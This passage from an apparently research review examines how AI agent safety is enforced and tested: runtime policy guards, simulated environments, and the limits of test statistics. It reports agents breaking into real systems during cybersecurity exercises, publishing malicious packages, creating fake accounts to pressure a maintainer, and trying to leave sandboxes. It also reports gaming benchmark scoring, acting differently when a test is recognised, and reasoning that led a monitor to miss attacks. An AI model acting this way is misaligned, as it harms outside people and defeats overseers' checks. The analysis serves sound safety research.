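Unlike a Simplex architecture, these guards have no verified backup to take over. When a monitor blocks an agent's tool call, the same untrusted model usually chooses the next action. The monitor checks that action too, but only against the rules it has. If a rule forbids reading an order with one tool, the agent can still get the same information from another tool that returns it, unless a rule covers that tool too. Blocking one action therefore does not limit the harm that later actions could do.

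Stopping the agent is the closest equivalent to a backup, and for a shop it is often good enough. But it may leave a task half finished, and sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. In the computer-security scenario, an agent that stops too early could leave a compromised machine connected to the network. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore include a rule that the machine must eventually be isolated, which a monitor cannot enforce just by blocking actions.

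The way a guard responds to a violation also affects how useful the agent remains. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses using Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging over four kinds of attack:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
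| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the suspicious call | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation helped the agent find another way to finish the task, but stopping the attacks still required the guard to block the call. The improvement is empirical, and no theorem guarantees that the agent will find a new plan or that the plan will be safe.

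### Where enforcement kept agents useful

On the benchmark that Sah and colleagues used, every run with Agent-C followed the policy, and agents were no less useful. The table gives the share of runs that followed the policy without a guard, and the share of tasks that agents completed within the policy with and without Agent-C.

| Model and domain | Followed policy, no guard | Completed within policy, no guard | Completed within policy, Agent-C |
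|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The larger models completed only slightly more tasks with enforcement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain on the 50 airline tasks amounts to less than one task. The safer conclusion for these models is that enforcement did not reduce usefulness. An agent can follow the policy without helping the customer, and more than half of the airline tasks remained unfinished.

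Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 scenarios for each domain in which a customer tries to make the agent break the policy. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 shop scenarios. With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain.

Model size alone cannot explain the contrast with the verifier tax, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in that study. Agent-C's solver applies exact rules and can read the shop's records, whereas Sah and colleagues relied on a small language model's judgement. They also used a different simulated customer and a stricter definition of a violation. Their audit counts any use of details the agent made up as a violation, while Agent-C's authentication formula accepts an email address from any source, so the same run could count as safe in the Agent-C study and unsafe in theirs.

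Tracking where values come from could close this gap. Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. But the protection depends on how values are labeled. CaMeLoT, for example, labels fixed values in the plan as trusted, so it would not catch a detail that the planning model had invented.

The shop and the airline are also unusually favourable settings. Each has a fixed set of tools, a written policy and records that the monitor can query, and a forbidden action often has an acceptable alternative. When one customer demanded a refund to a different payment account, the agent under Agent-C refused and passed the case to a member of staff. An agent that writes its own programs or works on other people's systems can act in many more ways, and its developers may have no complete policy to formalise. Its tasks can also be much longer. According to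 Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks may involve hundreds.

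## When tests in simulated environments are read as proof of agent safety

Nobody can yet prove that an agent will behave safely over a whole task, so developers mostly test agents in artificial environments and report how often they fail. In tau-bench, a shop's records are a mock database and a language model simulates the customer. Cybersecurity tests often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine on a closed practice network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag. Some tests for unintended behaviour have no fixed environment. In Petri, a tool from Anthropic, a language model simulates the other people and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls.

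Simulated environments let developers study dangerous actions without hurting anyone. But developers need further assumptions to apply the rate of dangerous actions they measure in simulation to real use.

### From a clean test to a claim of safety

Suppose an agent commits no violations in 150 simulated runs. A developer who concludes that it is safe to deploy also assumes that

1. the scoring would have caught any violation that matters
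2. 150 runs are enough, although by the 3/n rule the failure rate in these tests could still be as high as 2%
3. the test scenarios resemble the tasks the agent will get in use
4. the simulated tools and people respond as real ones would
5. the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test
6. the deployed agent has the same model, tools and safeguards as the tested one.

Simulations of collision avoidance need some of these assumptions too. But researchers based their encounter models on radar tracks of real traffic, and an ACAS Xu network gives the same advisory for the same inputs whether they come from a simulator or an aircraft.

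Developers can skip a step without noticing. Anthropic gives an example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that could not be completed legitimately, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees also found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

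Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. The difference was too small for its tests to distinguish from chance, and Anthropic had assumed that it was therefore too small to matter. But it probably did matter in a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, and none of the tests included such an exercise.

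### Full marks for the wrong work

A scoring program is a specification, and an agent can satisfy it without doing what the designers wanted. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that earned full marks on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of computer tasks. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. It submitted a change that switched off part of Lean's checking, along with a "proof" that the full check would have rejected. In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, copied them into the required format and passed all ten tests. In another run of that task, an agent did the work honestly and got the same score.

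In both cases the scoring ran in a separate environment, which prevents many kinds of cheating but cannot show whether an agent worked out a correct answer or copied it. Zheng and colleagues therefore record what happens on the host computer as well as what the agent writes. Their method was 96% accurate at detecting when an agent had actually exploited a weakness, compared with 36% for a detector that used only the transcript.

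These benchmarks measure ability, but safety tests can have the same weakness. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent changed a customer's record will miss an agent that read the record without permission but didn't change it.

### When the practice network was connected to the internet

Anthropic's September assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic had told the model each time that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and had an open connection. The prompts did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

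- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target because their names were nearly identical. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
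- An unreleased research model gained access to another organisation's system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it also broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information.

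Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had often referred to the internet as simulated, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. This assumed that the models believed what they wrote. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it should not have relied solely on the models' statements.

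A letter from Anthropic to Congress made a similar leap. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, according to which the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and the company later walked this back. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on despite strong evidence that the systems were real.

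Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

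Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Its behaviour in the reruns depended on what Anthropic added:

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 continued to act on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

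With the operator's message in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A test that included the message would have made the model look safe and missed the serious problem that appears without it.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing). It considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of failure, because the models pursued only their assigned tasks and did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model for a cyberattack. Its later tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that could not be completed within the rules, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs. Trying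 to leave a sandbox is less serious than attacking a company, but none of these tasks called for an attack.

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave models internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer did not. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as acknowledging that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that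 a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI then studied Mythos 5's behaviour in a full simulation of the incident. In long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its transcript with a summary to save space. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue while another program generated simulated tool results.

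After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A model's correct answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task.

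These experiments were also simulations, so a model that attacked might have recognised this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than earlier Anthropic models and produced no attacks, but it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. The researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. If so, the result partly reflects how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

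Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the incidents and found that whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had treated something in the environment as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. A model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks it is attacking a practice target. Developers therefore cannot correct a measured rate by assuming that recognition always makes models look safer.

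Simulated people are one of the clues that an agent is being tested. In Anthropic's tests, a language model writes their messages, and the company acknowledges that these can read as machine-written. A simulated person may also be easier to deal with than a real one. If a simulated customer always gives the right email address, for example, the test cannot show what the agent does with a wrong one.

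The opposite mistake, taking a real person for a simulated one, can do more damage. In the AISI incident, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file did not show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this error. Many training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes during training that it is in a simulation is usually right.

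### One model, three different rates

Even if a model doesn't recognise a test, the result depends on which scenarios the developers chose. Anthropic tested its models in three kinds of scenario based on recent incidents. The first was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. The second was the set of software tasks that the agent could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table shows the share of runs with a violation.

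| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that all five models were safe. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the test can detect bad behaviour, which makes a clean result more informative. But Mythos 5 also passed, although it had attacked real systems and attacked again in most of the simulated capture-the-flag runs. One difference is that the Hugging Face scenario explicitly told the model that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count as a solution.

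The models' ranking also changes between scenarios. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate in the sandbox test.

None of these scenarios comes from a known distribution of what people ask agents to do. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions it created, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, occur in actual use. The problem is common in research on agents. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for nine main claims in their review and gave seven the lowest rating, because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow domains. They expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

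### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment risk on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. The report rates the risk as low, which the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes is a step up from "very low" in the previous report.

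METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

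METR therefore accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. This matters because a reason based on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, even if every test result stays the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

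The PyPI incident supports METR's doubts about monitoring. Anthropic ran the transcript through an offline monitor, a language model that reviews an agent's work afterwards, and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions while the agent is working, reliably catch such behaviour.

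Better access would not resolve everything either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

### Alarming results and real frequencies

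People can also read too much into bad results. One violation disproves the claim that an agent never misbehaves, but it does not show how often the agent will misbehave in use.

Anthropic warns against treating Mythos 5's 82% rate in the capture-the-flag scenario as a frequency, partly because the language model running the test tries to provoke misconduct. To estimate how often such behaviour would occur in use, we would have to multiply the rate by the share of real tasks that create similar conditions. The model would do something severely harmful in about one task in 120 if that share were one in 100, but in about one in 120,000 if it were one in 100,000. No one knows which share is closer to the truth, and the rate under those conditions might also differ outside a simulation.

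Zheng and colleagues found at least one episode of cheating in 69% of the 456 runs that people had examined and labelled. But they had selected those runs from more than 31,000, and the set includes cheating that someone had deliberately provoked, so 69% is not an estimate of the share of all runs that contain cheating. That share would be about 1% if none of the other runs contained any, but it could be much higher.

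A count of real incidents doesn't by itself give a rate either. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is reassuring about its own past use. But dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate the risk in a long, impossible task with an open internet connection, because most of those transcripts did not involve such a task.

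A single good outcome can also mislead. According to Anthropic's July report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, only the most recent model had recognised a real target and stopped without being asked. Anthropic warned at the time that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later reran that model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

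Misconduct in a test can matter even if the model correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Some evaluators might disregard it because attacking a practice target harms nobody, but Mythos 5 also described its environment as simulated while it was attacking real systems. Such statements therefore don't reliably distinguish harmless behaviour from dangerous behaviour. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation. This evidence is a good reason to investigate and fix the behaviour, but it does not show how often the behaviour occurs.

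Comparisons within one test are usually more reliable than the rates themselves. The gap between 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5, over 150 runs, is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in that scenario. Anthropic is more cautious about the exact order of its models, because small details of the automated tester can affect the results.

### What a test result should state

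A sound claim based on such tests specifies the exact model, its tools and safeguards, and its instructions, including what it was forbidden to do. It includes how the developers chose the scenarios and whether anyone tried to provoke a failure. It also defines a violation, describes how the scoring detects one, and gives the number of runs and a margin of error. Since models may recognise a test, the claim should report how often they did and how they behaved in those runs.

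For Mythos 5.1, such a claim might read as follows. An automated tester tried to provoke misconduct in 150 runs of a simulated capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, and the model took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of them. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 41%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that the environment was fake. The result applies to that exercise. Extending it to deployed agents would require data on how often they face impossible tasks with unclear limits and whether they act the same way when the people and systems are real.
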